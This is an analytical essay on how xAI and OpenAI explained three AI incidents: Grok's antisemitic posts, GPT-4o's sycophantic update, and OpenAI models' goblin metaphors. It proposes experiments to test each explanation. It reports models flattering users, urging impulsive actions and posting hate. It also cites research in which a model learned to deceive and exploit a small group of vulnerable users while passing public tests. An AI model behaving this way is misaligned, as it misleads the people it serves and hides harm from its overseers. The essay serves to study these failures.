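The public files offer some support for xAI's account. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese developer site's copy of the four files that xAI published in May, contains none of the three lines that xAI blamed. But it includes, word for word, two of the other eight lines in the July list, including the statement that Grok does "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". So the July list looks like real xAI text from the same family of prompts.

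But if the instructions really were old, Grok may once have run on them without praising Hitler. In that case, the instructions alone were not enough, and something newer in the model or the rest of the prompt must have contributed. xAI did not say when the instructions were last in use. If it did, public posts from that time might show how Grok behaved under them. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 169,137 of Grok's replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, each with the post that prompted it. The collection leaves out deleted posts, which might include the worst ones.

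xAI's explanation doesn't cover at least one reply, which Grok posted on Sunday, July 6, more than a day before the update. The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported that Grok blamed "Jewish executives" in that reply. The public prompt edits might account for it, but their dates are uncertain. Hansen dated them to Monday, while The Decoder reported that the "politically incorrect" instruction was in place by July 6. The repository's dates don't resolve this, because xAI updated it by hand and a file's date may not match the date the bot started using it.

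Publishing prompts is still useful because it gives testers exact wording to try, and a dated history lets them see what changed. But as Willison argued, the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would still have missed the July lines if they covered only the prompt files. xAI would need to publish the full text that reaches the model, including anything other code adds, but without users' private data. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI as doing so.

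### Was it independent of the model?

The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" could mean only that xAI changed some code and left the model's weights alone. It could also mean, more broadly, that any other model would have written similar posts under the same instructions. A business deciding whether to build a product on Grok needs to know whether the broader claim is true.

There is some evidence for the narrow meaning. xAI said that no other service using Grok was affected, and thezvi wrote that by all reports the private version of Grok had behaved normally. If both versions ran on the same weights, something else must have caused the difference. But outsiders don't know whether they shared weights, and fewer people were trying to provoke the private version, which could also explain why it behaved normally.

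Testing the broad meaning requires an experiment that varies both the model and the prompt. A tester would take the threads where Grok posted antisemitic replies and give each one to Grok 3, the model in use at the time, and to another company's model. Each model would answer once with the three lines in its prompt and once with neutral lines of the same length. Everything else, including any search results, would stay the same. The percentages below, which show the share of antisemitic replies, are invented to illustrate how to read the results.

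| Grok with the lines | Grok without | Other model with | Other model without | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | The lines are enough on either model |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | It takes both the lines and something about Grok |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | Grok does it without the lines |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The threads provoke both models, whatever the lines |

Only the first row supports xAI's claim in the broad sense. Real results would be messier, so a tester would calculate how much more the lines do to Grok than to the other model:

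interaction = (Grok with − Grok without) − (other with − other without).

If the four rates were 20%, 2%, 1% and 0%, the lines would raise the rate by 18 percentage points on Grok and 1 point on the other model, an interaction of 17 points. By the sample-size formula in Miller's guide, about 385 replies in each cell would be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from zero.

xAI's ablations, as it described them, could fill in only the Grok half of the table. They could show that the lines made a difference to Grok, but not that another model would have reacted the same way. The choice of the other model also matters. A lightly trained open model might copy the thread as readily as Grok did, so it would be better to test several. xAI could also use a Grok checkpoint from June, which would show whether recent training had made the bot easier to provoke.

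The second row seems the most likely, because a prompt affects which learned patterns a model draws on, and Grok's training text includes posts on X. *Alignment fine-tuning is character writing* describes a harmless case in which a model, given a 300-word description of a half-French character to play, started talking about wine and cheese, which the writer had not asked for. Similarly, an instruction to reply like a human and match the tone of a hateful thread makes a hateful reply more likely if the model has learned to write one and its later training has not made it refuse. By the "but for" test, both the instruction and the training would then be causes.

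Several people doubted at the time that a prompt alone could explain the posts. The programmer Ian Bicking objected, in a comment Willison quoted, that a small prompt change cannot push other models into Nazism. Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was the more likely explanation. Both were responding to the public "politically incorrect" instruction, before xAI had named the other instructions. One of those, about matching a thread's tone, is a more plausible trigger. Their point about training still applies, but neither reported testing it.

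### What outsiders have tested

No outsider appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the July posts using the prompt lines xAI named. The closest test is one the New York Times ran of Grok's politics. According to The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using system prompts xAI had published on different dates. By July 11, the answers had moved right on more than half the questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) adds that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues.

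The Times also tried Grok without those prompts and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. For political slant, this covers three of the four combinations of model and prompt, leaving out ChatGPT or Gemini with Grok's prompt. The test shows that a few lines of a prompt can noticeably shift Grok's answers, but it used the public prompts and did not measure antisemitism.

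xAI already has the material for a better test. To check its fix, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. If it released those threads, with users' names removed and the full prompt attached, they would make a reproducible test case. Screenshots are a poor substitute, because posts addressed to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

The same odd reply can also have more than one cause. A few days after the incident, the newer model, Grok 4, also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that when users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found jokes about the first episode. xAI published the prompt changes meant to stop this, so outsiders could ask the same question with and without the new lines.

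### Who changed the prompt

Experiments on the model cannot show who edited its prompt, because a line has the same effect whoever wrote it. In February 2025, when Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the employee had not asked for approval and that Musk was not involved. In May, xAI said that another prompt change had bypassed its code review but did not say who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported.

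This left room for speculation about Musk. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that he had just shared a post about murdered white farmers, and that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where he was about to land. It acknowledged that there was no proof. The timing is compatible with Musk making the change, an employee making it to please him, or an employee making it for some other reason.

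xAI's access records could narrow this down. They should show which account made the edit, from which device, who approved it, and whether someone used special privileges to skip the review. Even then, an account is not a person, since colleagues can share passwords or act on a spoken order. To establish that the change was "unauthorized", an investigator would also need the rules in force that day on who could change the prompt, and any messages in which someone with that power asked for it.

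The July statement does not name anyone either, and says the update triggered an "unintended action". The same kinds of records could show who wrote and approved the update, and whether the May promise to review every prompt change also covered code that adds text to the prompt.

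## OpenAI's explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update

xAI could at least print the lines it blamed. In spring 2025 OpenAI had to explain a fault that came from training, which leaves no such text to print. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users talked to, and the model began to flatter people. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear.

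OpenAI watched the update for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Two explanations in one week

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not mention combined changes or a weakened reward.

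The second account, dated May 2, gives a longer causal chain. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

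OpenAI hedged nearly every step of its causal explanation. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in the combined effect. It used "we believe" to introduce the claim that the primary reward was weakened, and said that user feedback "can sometimes" favor agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI made one causal claim without a hedge, that the primary reward "had been holding sycophancy in check", and gave no evidence for it.

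People who repeat OpenAI's explanation tend to drop its hedges. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, cites OpenAI as attributing the problem to the thumbs signal. OpenAI had given that signal as an example of several changes that might have contributed.

The two accounts also appear to differ on whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new. In the first, OpenAI said it already used this feedback to teach its models. In the second, it said the update "introduced" a reward based on it. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment that reuses OpenAI's title, was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. The accounts can both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing example answers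 for fine-tuning. But if earlier updates had used the ratings as a reward without causing trouble, that use alone would not explain what happened in April. OpenAI could have cleared this up with a sentence on how it had used the ratings before.

The second report was mostly well received. Willison, who had called the first one "relatively thin", compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the admission that the company had run no sycophancy evaluation before launch. Ryan Lowe, who had also worked there, appreciated the detail but thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. John Pressman, who writes about language models, was less satisfied, arguing that outsiders still could not tell a botched release from something far more serious.

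Pressman's objection seems right about the cause but too harsh about the decision to launch. OpenAI explained that decision quite fully. It launched the update because the quantitative results looked good, even though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off".

### How a new reward can weaken an old one

When a developer trains a model on several reward signals, it has to combine them, and a weighted average is a simple way to do so. Take two possible answers to someone's business plan, with invented scores. The frank answer gets 0.7 from the primary reward and 0.4 from a model that predicts thumbs-ups. The flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

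frank answer = 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*.

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above 0.2. At a weight of 0.15, the frank answer still leads by 0.655 to 0.63. Now suppose a second change lets the model use what it remembers about the user, and the more personal flattery scores 1.0 on the thumbs signal. At the same weight, the flattering answer now scores 0.66, which beats the frank answer's 0.655. With the second change but no thumbs signal, the frank answer would have won by 0.7 to 0.6. Two changes can therefore reverse the ranking together even if neither would do so alone.

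The mechanism OpenAI describes is therefore coherent. But OpenAI did not publish the actual weights before and after the update, or the scores that each signal gave to frank and flattering answers, and both are needed to check whether the mechanism operated in April 2025.

### Separating the changes

Suppose GPT-4o flatters in 4% of its answers with none of the changes, in 5% with any one of them and in 16% with all three. Each change adds one percentage point on its own, so adding their separate effects to the original 4% gives 7%. The other nine points come from combining changes, but these five results aren't enough to tell which combination is responsible, as two invented cases show.

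| Changes in the model | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| User feedback | 5% | 5% |
| Memory | 5% | 5% |
| Fresher data | 5% | 5% |
| User feedback and memory | 15% | 6% |
| User feedback and fresher data | 6% | 6% |
| Memory and fresher data | 6% | 6% |
| All three | 16% | 16% |

In case A, user feedback and memory together produce the nine points, and the fresher data has little effect. In case B, all three changes are needed to produce them. A company that has tested each change alone and then all three together has results for five of the eight rows, and those five are the same in both cases.

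In case A, removing either the feedback change or the memory change alone from the bundle cuts flattery by ten points, although the whole increase is only twelve. Both changes are causes by the "but for" test, but even with the full table, there is no single way to split the increase between them.

Each row requires at least one separate training run, and preferably several. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one or two days to train one iteration of a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, three runs for each of the eight rows would occupy the same chips for 24 to 48 days, which is expensive but possible for a company of OpenAI's size. The words "among others" mean that the list of changes is incomplete, and if there were ten, they would have 1,024 combinations. A tester would then start from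 the full bundle and remove one change at a time. Tracing one behavior to one reward, as OpenAI later did for the goblins in its models' answers, is simpler.

OpenAI wrote that it tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have had checkpoints for several of these rows. But its launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so its statement that the changes "looked beneficial individually" does not show that each one left flattery unchanged. The finished update also looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests run before release, without live users), even though it was plainly sycophantic. A single change that caused nearly all the flattery could have passed the same tests, so the published results are no better evidence for a combination of changes than for a single cause.

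A sycophancy test might still have missed the effect of each change on its own, because telling a 5% rate from a 4% rate takes thousands of answers from each version. But even a small test would probably have caught the combined effect, since telling 16% from 4% takes only about 95 answers from each version by Miller's formula.

### The records OpenAI kept

Someone checking the explanation would also want to see the evaluations. OpenAI named broad subjects (math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness) and wrote that the results "generally looked good". It gave no test names or scores, and "generally" could mean that some results looked bad.

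OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model before everyone else did. If OpenAI assigned these users at random, this was a clean test of the update as a whole. But its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. More thumbs-ups would therefore show that the training had worked, but not whether the answers were better. OpenAI could use the same data to show whether users had rewarded flattery. A grader would mark which answers in each group were flattering, and OpenAI would publish how many flattering and ordinary answers did and did not get a thumbs-up. Publishing these four counts would not expose anyone's conversation.

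The withdrawn checkpoint is the most useful record, but outsiders can no longer access it. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for ChatGPT's version of the model, as shut down on February 17. As of November 2026, OpenAI still served two versions of GPT-4o to developers, from August 6 and November 20, 2024, and planned to shut both down on January 14, 2027. Both are older than the April 2025 update. Outsiders can use them to study how a predecessor of the flattering model behaved, but they can compare it only with the answers people saved from the flattering model.

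### Experiments that train on users' reactions

Other researchers have tested whether rewarding a model for users' approval can have this kind of effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In another, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded encouragement.

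Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The model came to agree with even the most extreme political views, and it urged the therapy users on. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such answers, the model learned to identify those users from details in their background and gave everyone else sound advice. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did not help much. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger primary signal reliably limits flattery, although safety data is only a rough stand-in for OpenAI's primary reward. The simulated users were also built to be exploitable, so Williams and colleagues showed what such feedback can teach a model but not how often real people give it.

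The test by Han and colleagues is much closer to OpenAI's situation, because it used real people and mixed their reactions with other rewards. Users of Meta's chatbot could mark an answer with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict the hearts and used its predictions as a third reward, alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on that third reward. In the live test, each version received at least a million prompts.

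| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, relative to weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness row fits OpenAI's explanation of a weakened primary reward. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its score fell as the weight on hearts rose. The last row shows a habit that an outsider can trace from the data through the reward to the behavior. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes to people who had not finished talking. It did this more as the weight on hearts rose.

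The tone also became more positive, but Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy itself, and a chatbot can be cheerful and still tell someone that their plan is bad. They also report one run for each weight, so some of the differences could be due to chance variation in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper by another team on chatbots that play characters, used predicted thumbs-ups only to pick example answers for fine-tuning, and called the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

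OpenAI's cautious wording, that user feedback "can sometimes favor" agreeable answers, seems about right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that human raters sometimes favored sycophantic answers and suggested that this was part of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings and found it weak. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. That gap of 8.6 points grew to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For the same kind of claim in a collection from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer was preferred more often,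 by 2.3 points.

A weak preference can have a large effect because training selects for it again and again. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a number *N* to represent how hard the training optimizes. In the extreme case, flattering answers always score highest. If 4% of a model's candidate answers are flattering, keeping the best of 4 candidates then gives a flattering answer 15% of the time, and keeping the best of 16 gives one 48% of the time.

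Memory may deserve more suspicion as a cause than OpenAI gave it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any retraining. Their questions were designed to elicit such agreement, and ChatGPT's memory may work differently from an inserted profile. But in April 2025, a user could have tried a version of this test by asking ChatGPT the same questions with memory on and off.

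The fresher data may also have contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three sycophancy tests to the released checkpoints of three small open models. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, each model already had at least 92% of its later score. In one model, the largest jump on one of the tests, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. None of these models learned from thumbs ratings, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's new reward as the cause, but they do make it unwise to blame the reward without checking the other training stages.

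A reward built on users' reactions can make a chatbot worse in roughly the way OpenAI described, but the evidence that it did so in April 2025 is much weaker. Determining whether the cause was that reward, the memory change, the new data or some mixture would require inspecting or repeating training runs, which only OpenAI can do.

### A sycophancy test before and after the update

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It could also have released one, including the questions, the grading instructions, and the models' answers from before and after the update. Others could then have graded the answers themselves, even after the models were no longer available. If OpenAI has kept both checkpoints, it could still release such an evaluation now.

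The choice of test would matter a good deal. One of the models that Yang and colleagues studied became less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged (from 65.9% to 53.4%) between its base version and the end of supervised fine-tuning, but more likely to echo the user's opinions (from 71.4% to 91.8%). Either test alone would have given the wrong impression. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in 13 open checkpoints. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed in its prompt, but the tendency to give way when a user objected came mostly from later training. The behavior OpenAI described, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, differs from both, and a quiz with right answers would not measure it.

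Harm aimed at a few users is the hardest to catch. Williams and colleagues ran public sycophancy and toxicity tests on the model that exploited 2% of its users, and it scored no worse than the original model. They recommend also inspecting answers to prompts like those used in training, which only the developer can do.

A good test would have shown that the update was more sycophantic than the previous model, by how much, and in which situations. It would not have identified the cause, because the update combined several changes. To find out whether the thumbs reward was the cause, OpenAI would have to run the same test on a model trained with all the other changes but without that reward.

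## OpenAI's explanation of goblins in its models' answers

A year after the flattering update, OpenAI traced another learned behavior to a reward signal, and this time it published measurements. Its models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. The habit did little harm. It is also unusually easy to measure, because a computer can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers without the judgment needed to decide whether an answer flatters.

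ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), a reward signal meant to teach the Nerdy personality gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures, and the use of these metaphors then spread to answers outside that personality.

### The rise after GPT-5.1

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

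A rise of 175% multiplies a rate by 2.75. OpenAI did not give the rate, so mentions of goblins could have gone from 4 to 11 in every million answers or in every thousand. They became more common around the launch, but the figure doesn't show why. People may have asked GPT-5.1 different questions. The rise could also have been chance, since anyone who checks enough rare words will find a few whose use has doubled by chance. The much larger rise a few months later, with GPT-5.4, makes that explanation implausible.

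### Seventy-eight times the rate

After GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where the goblins were. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". All other answers together therefore made up 97.5% of the total and 33.3% of the mentions, which gives

rate in Nerdy answers / rate in other answers = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78.

Answers in the Nerdy style mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers, counting every mention in an answer. If users of the Nerdy style were otherwise like other users, the style would be responsible for at least 98.7% (1 − 1/78) of the goblin mentions in their answers.

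But users chose the style themselves, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The style also combines a system prompt with associated training. OpenAI published most of the prompt, which includes instructions to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI acknowledged that the prompt partly explained the quirk. Testing the prompt on a model not trained on the Nerdy reward would show how much of the prompt's effect depends on that training.

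OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in mid-March 2026, and its chart of goblin mentions shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. If former Nerdy users began to get goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. Retiring the style was an intervention on the prompt, so it supports the claim that the Nerdy prompt made the model mention goblins more often, but it doesn't show how the model came to respond to the prompt that way.

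### The reward that favored creature words

OpenAI then used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

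Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins turn up mainly in tasks where every answer scores well. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, of which 16 favored the creatures. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the datasets are independent. However, OpenAI did not report the size of the advantage or the scores from the other reward signals. A reward that slightly favored goblins in 16 datasets and strongly penalized them in five could have made them less common overall.

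The audit also doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. OpenAI could test whether the word mattered, without training a model, by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in a few thousand saved answers and scoring them again.

For the spread of the habit, however, the distinction hardly matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that merely accompanies high-scoring answers. They derived a formula that biologists already knew as the Price equation. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, it says

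change in the trait's average level = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer and *ω* is the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. Suppose 2% of answers mention goblins and a step makes each of those answers 10% more likely. The covariance is 0.02 × 1.1 − 0.02, or 0.002, and the rate rises to 2.2%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the user. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following nearly every wrong one. A reward for nerdy playfulness could have spread goblins in the same way.

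### Growth with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked how often they appeared with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt would be proportional to a rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Since OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, it concluded that the habit had transferred to answers without the prompt.

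*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such transfer can happen. The study fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins, using a different system prompt for each of 15 training runs, and then tested each model under other prompts. The habit spread widely when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but when it was learned under some of the other prompts, it stayed largely confined to the training prompt. Across goblins and three other behaviors, a habit tended to spread less if the training prompt had put the model in an internal state far from its usual one (the correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models). The Nerdy prompt asks for a strong personality, so one might expect only modest spread from it, although the study trained on example answers that always mentioned goblins, which is a cruder method than a reward that sometimes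 favors mentioning them.

A shared cause would also produce parallel growth. If another reward, perhaps one for vivid writing, applied to all answers and favored creature words, both rates would have risen without any transfer. Publishing the audit scores for the other rewards would help rule this out.

A chart in OpenAI's report complicates the company's explanation. It compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) gives most of the figures, and PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figure for the Friendly personality.

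| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Professional, Efficient | Little change or a slight fall | About 1 |

These proportions are far from equal. The two results may still be compatible, because the chart compares released models on whatever users asked, and a prompt for a professional tone may suppress mentions of goblins that the model would otherwise produce. The pattern would fit equally well with a habit that transfers most easily between similar styles or with a second cause that acts on playful writing in general.

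### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI conceded that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1 and linked to a Reddit thread. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a language blog, reports when the words first appeared in the author's own chats. "Gremlin" appeared on November 23, 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o, and "goblin" on March 27, 2025, more than seven months before GPT-5.1. The author suspects the habit came from social media, since users of Tumblr and Reddit call themselves goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on posts from both sites.

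One person's chats can show that the word was in use but not how common it was. OpenAI also did not say when it first trained on the Nerdy reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether these chats came before that training.

OpenAI argued against an internet trend as the cause, because a trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This argument is weak, since a word picked up from playful posts would appear mostly in playful answers. The blogger saw the creatures in casual chats but never in Codex, and suspected that an authoritative tone kept them out.

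The reward could still be a cause even if the habit appeared early. By the Price equation, training can only amplify a trait that some answers already show. The model may have learned to mention goblins from internet text, and the Nerdy reward may have made those mentions more common, in which case both are causes.

### Why GPT-5.5 had even more

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy style, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI also described a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Some of the model's answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

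OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", which the model could have imitated. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not say how many goblin and gremlin examples there were, or how many of them earlier models had written.

Imitation alone should not make a habit more common. A model trained on a representative sample of answers, 1% of which mention goblins, should mention them in about 1% of its own. Growth requires some kind of selection. If the people or programs choosing the examples are 1.5 times as likely to keep an answer that mentions goblins, the share rises to 1.5% after one generation and 3.3% after three. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive models, each trained on the previous one's output. The traits usually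 faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. However, the training data in those experiments was unrelated to the traits, whereas a model can copy goblins directly from example answers.

A simpler possibility is that OpenAI was still using the Nerdy reward when it trained GPT-5.5. Withdrawing a style from users does not remove its reward from a training run that has already started, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the date it removed the reward. If GPT-5.5 was trained with the reward, a feedback loop isn't needed to explain the further rise. Otherwise, recycled answers or some unidentified cause must explain it. The change history for the training run would show whether the reward was used.

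### What the Codex command can confirm

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported on the instruction, which anyone could read in Codex's public code.

OpenAI's report includes a command that copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. Few incident reports offer a ready-made ablation like this. A tester can run the same tasks with and without those lines for as long as OpenAI serves the model. If goblins appear in 1% of answers without the lines and 0.1% with them, about 1,060 answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference.

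Removing the instruction can confirm that GPT-5.5 has a habit of mentioning goblins and that the instruction suppresses it, but it can't show where the habit came from. A model would start mentioning goblins once the instruction was gone whether it had learned the habit from Tumblr or from the Nerdy reward.

Outsiders had some evidence of the habit even without the command. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service that compares models and doesn't use the suppressing instruction. Arena had plotted creature words across OpenAI's models from its own traffic. The post also describes about an hour of attempts to elicit goblins through the API, which mostly failed. Asked ten times for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure.

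The author took the absence of goblins in ten answers as evidence against an artifact of training on human feedback, but later linked to OpenAI's report and conceded the point. Ten answers without goblins rule out only rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. The questions were also poorly suited to detecting the habit, which showed up in metaphors and not in word games.

### Retraining without the reward

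OpenAI's remedy does not test its diagnosis, because the company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would take a checkpoint saved before training with the Nerdy reward, train copies of it in four different ways, and count mentions of goblins in their answers when the Nerdy prompt isn't used. The table shows whether each explanation predicts more mentions after each kind of training.

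| Training run | Reward transfers directly | Model imitates recycled answers | Something else, such as another reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward, unfiltered examples | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Nerdy reward, filtered examples | Rise | No rise | Rise |
| No Nerdy reward, unfiltered examples | No rise | Rise | Rise |
| No Nerdy reward, filtered examples | No rise | No rise | Rise |

A rise in the third run would not explain why the recycled answers contained goblins. The Nerdy reward could have influenced the earlier model that wrote them, so OpenAI would have to repeat the experiment for that model.

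Three runs for each row would make twelve runs, which would take 12 to 24 days on the 256 chips that Meta used for its chatbot. OpenAI's models would probably need more computing time. Scoring the answers would add almost none, because it is just a word search.

### Tracing the habit to training examples

Training-data attribution tries to avoid retraining by estimating which examples mattered. The best-known method, influence functions, asks how the model's prediction of an output would change if one example had been missing. For a training example *z* and an output *z*′, the estimate is

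influence of *z* on *z*′ = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇*L* measures how that error changes when each of the model's weights changes slightly, and *H* describes how the error curves around the trained weights. A training example gets a high score if adjusting the weights to predict it better would also make the model better at predicting the output. For an answer that mentions a goblin, the method would rank the training examples by how much each contributed to it.

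Computing the effect exactly would require retraining the model once per example. The formula avoids retraining, but for a large model *H* is too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. Even these require at least one pass through the training data being scored. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scored a sample of about five million sentences because the full collection would have taken too much computation.

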